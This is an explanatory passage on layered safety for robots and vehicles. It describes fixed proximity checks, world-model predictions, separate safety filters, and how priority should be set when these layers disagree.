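The Safety Protection System tests before delivery whether the robot's controller meets these requirements, and later, during operation, blocks any action that would violate one. Using the same rules at both stages makes it less likely that a requirement is written down but never enforced. Woodman and colleagues inserted faults into the sensors and controllers of a simulated robot and report that the system consistently identified and handled them. This is evidence that the system works for those kinds of faults, but it provides little evidence about hazards that the analysis did not find.

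Negri proposes a supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation software. The existing safety logic has only two responses, normal operation and an emergency stop. The supervisor adds intermediate responses, such as slowing to 0.5 m/s when the robot's sensors degrade or the scene no longer resembles its training data. It also requires an acknowledgement of every safety command within 10 milliseconds and repeats the command if none arrives, which addresses the lost emergency stop. In March 2026 the design was still in development, and a planned trial on ten robots had not begun.

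In several scenarios of the warehouse analysis, the robot issues no stop command because its world model contains no person. In any layered design, the proximity check therefore has to read a sensor directly. A check that takes its distances from the world model is not independent, even if it runs on its own processor.

The separation rule can also work inside the robot's ordinary controller. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a controller that predicts the smallest distance between person and robot over the time the robot would need to stop, and limits the robot's movements accordingly. The robot then slows down before the person reaches the protective field, so it needs fewer abrupt stops. A separate scanner can remain in place in case the prediction is wrong.

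In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (September 2026), Ma and colleagues argue that a world model's output should inform safety enforcement but remain distinct from it. In their framework, the world model passes on the predicted consequences of an action, the uncertainty about them, and any assumptions that the evidence does not yet support. A separate safety filter then accepts, changes or rejects the action under its own assumptions.

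Before relying on a prediction, the system checks that the observations are recent, the model applies to the present conditions, evidence supports the risk limits and a backup action is available. In the left-turn example, the world model might predict that the car could not stop in time for a hidden pedestrian, and the filter could then lower the speed limit. If the system cannot determine whether anyone is there, the car can creep forward to get a better view, wait, or give up the turn.

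The main advantage of this separation is that a poor prediction cannot disable enforcement. A filter that relied only on the prediction would pass a hazardous action if the world model missed the hazard, so the filter needs some information from outside the world model. The framework is still conceptual, but the Tempe collision is a strong argument for the same principle.

### When the layers disagree

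If the fixed check signals a stop but the world model predicts that it is safe to continue, the robot should stop. The fixed check uses its own sensor and reacts in about a tenth of a second, and engineers can verify it much more thoroughly than the world model. Stopping unnecessarily also usually wastes only a few seconds, while wrongly continuing can kill someone.

If the fixed check is satisfied but the world model predicts a hazard, the robot should act on the prediction. A clear protective field shows only that nobody is too close, so the fixed check would miss a hazard such as plastic on a hot plate. Each layer can therefore add restrictions but cannot remove the other's. Both layers take priority over the planner, whose goal is to finish the task.

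This rule has an exception when stopping is itself dangerous, as with the arm that freezes over the hot plate. A car should not stop on a railway crossing, and a humanoid that stops in mid-stride may fall on the person it stopped for. For such cases, designers should define another safe response in advance, such as lifting the bowl away slowly. The world model may request this movement, but the safety-rated layer should limit its speed and force and still stop it on contact. If the world model could freely override the stop, the common-cause failure would return, because the error that led the robot into danger could also make the model predict that moving on was safe.

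After the Tempe collision, Uber and Volvo made priority between the two braking systems depend on the circumstances. This can be sensible when both systems command braking and differ only in how hard, but it would be risky if it let one system cancel the other's braking altogether.

Giving the fixed check priority also makes its false alarms more disruptive, and people may respond by weakening it. Uber introduced its one-second delay to deal with false alarms. A warehouse manager whose robots stop for every passing trolley has a similar reason to shrink the protective fields. Slowing down in a warning field and planning routes that keep clear of people both reduce the number of stops, so a good world model can make it easier to leave the fixed check switched on.
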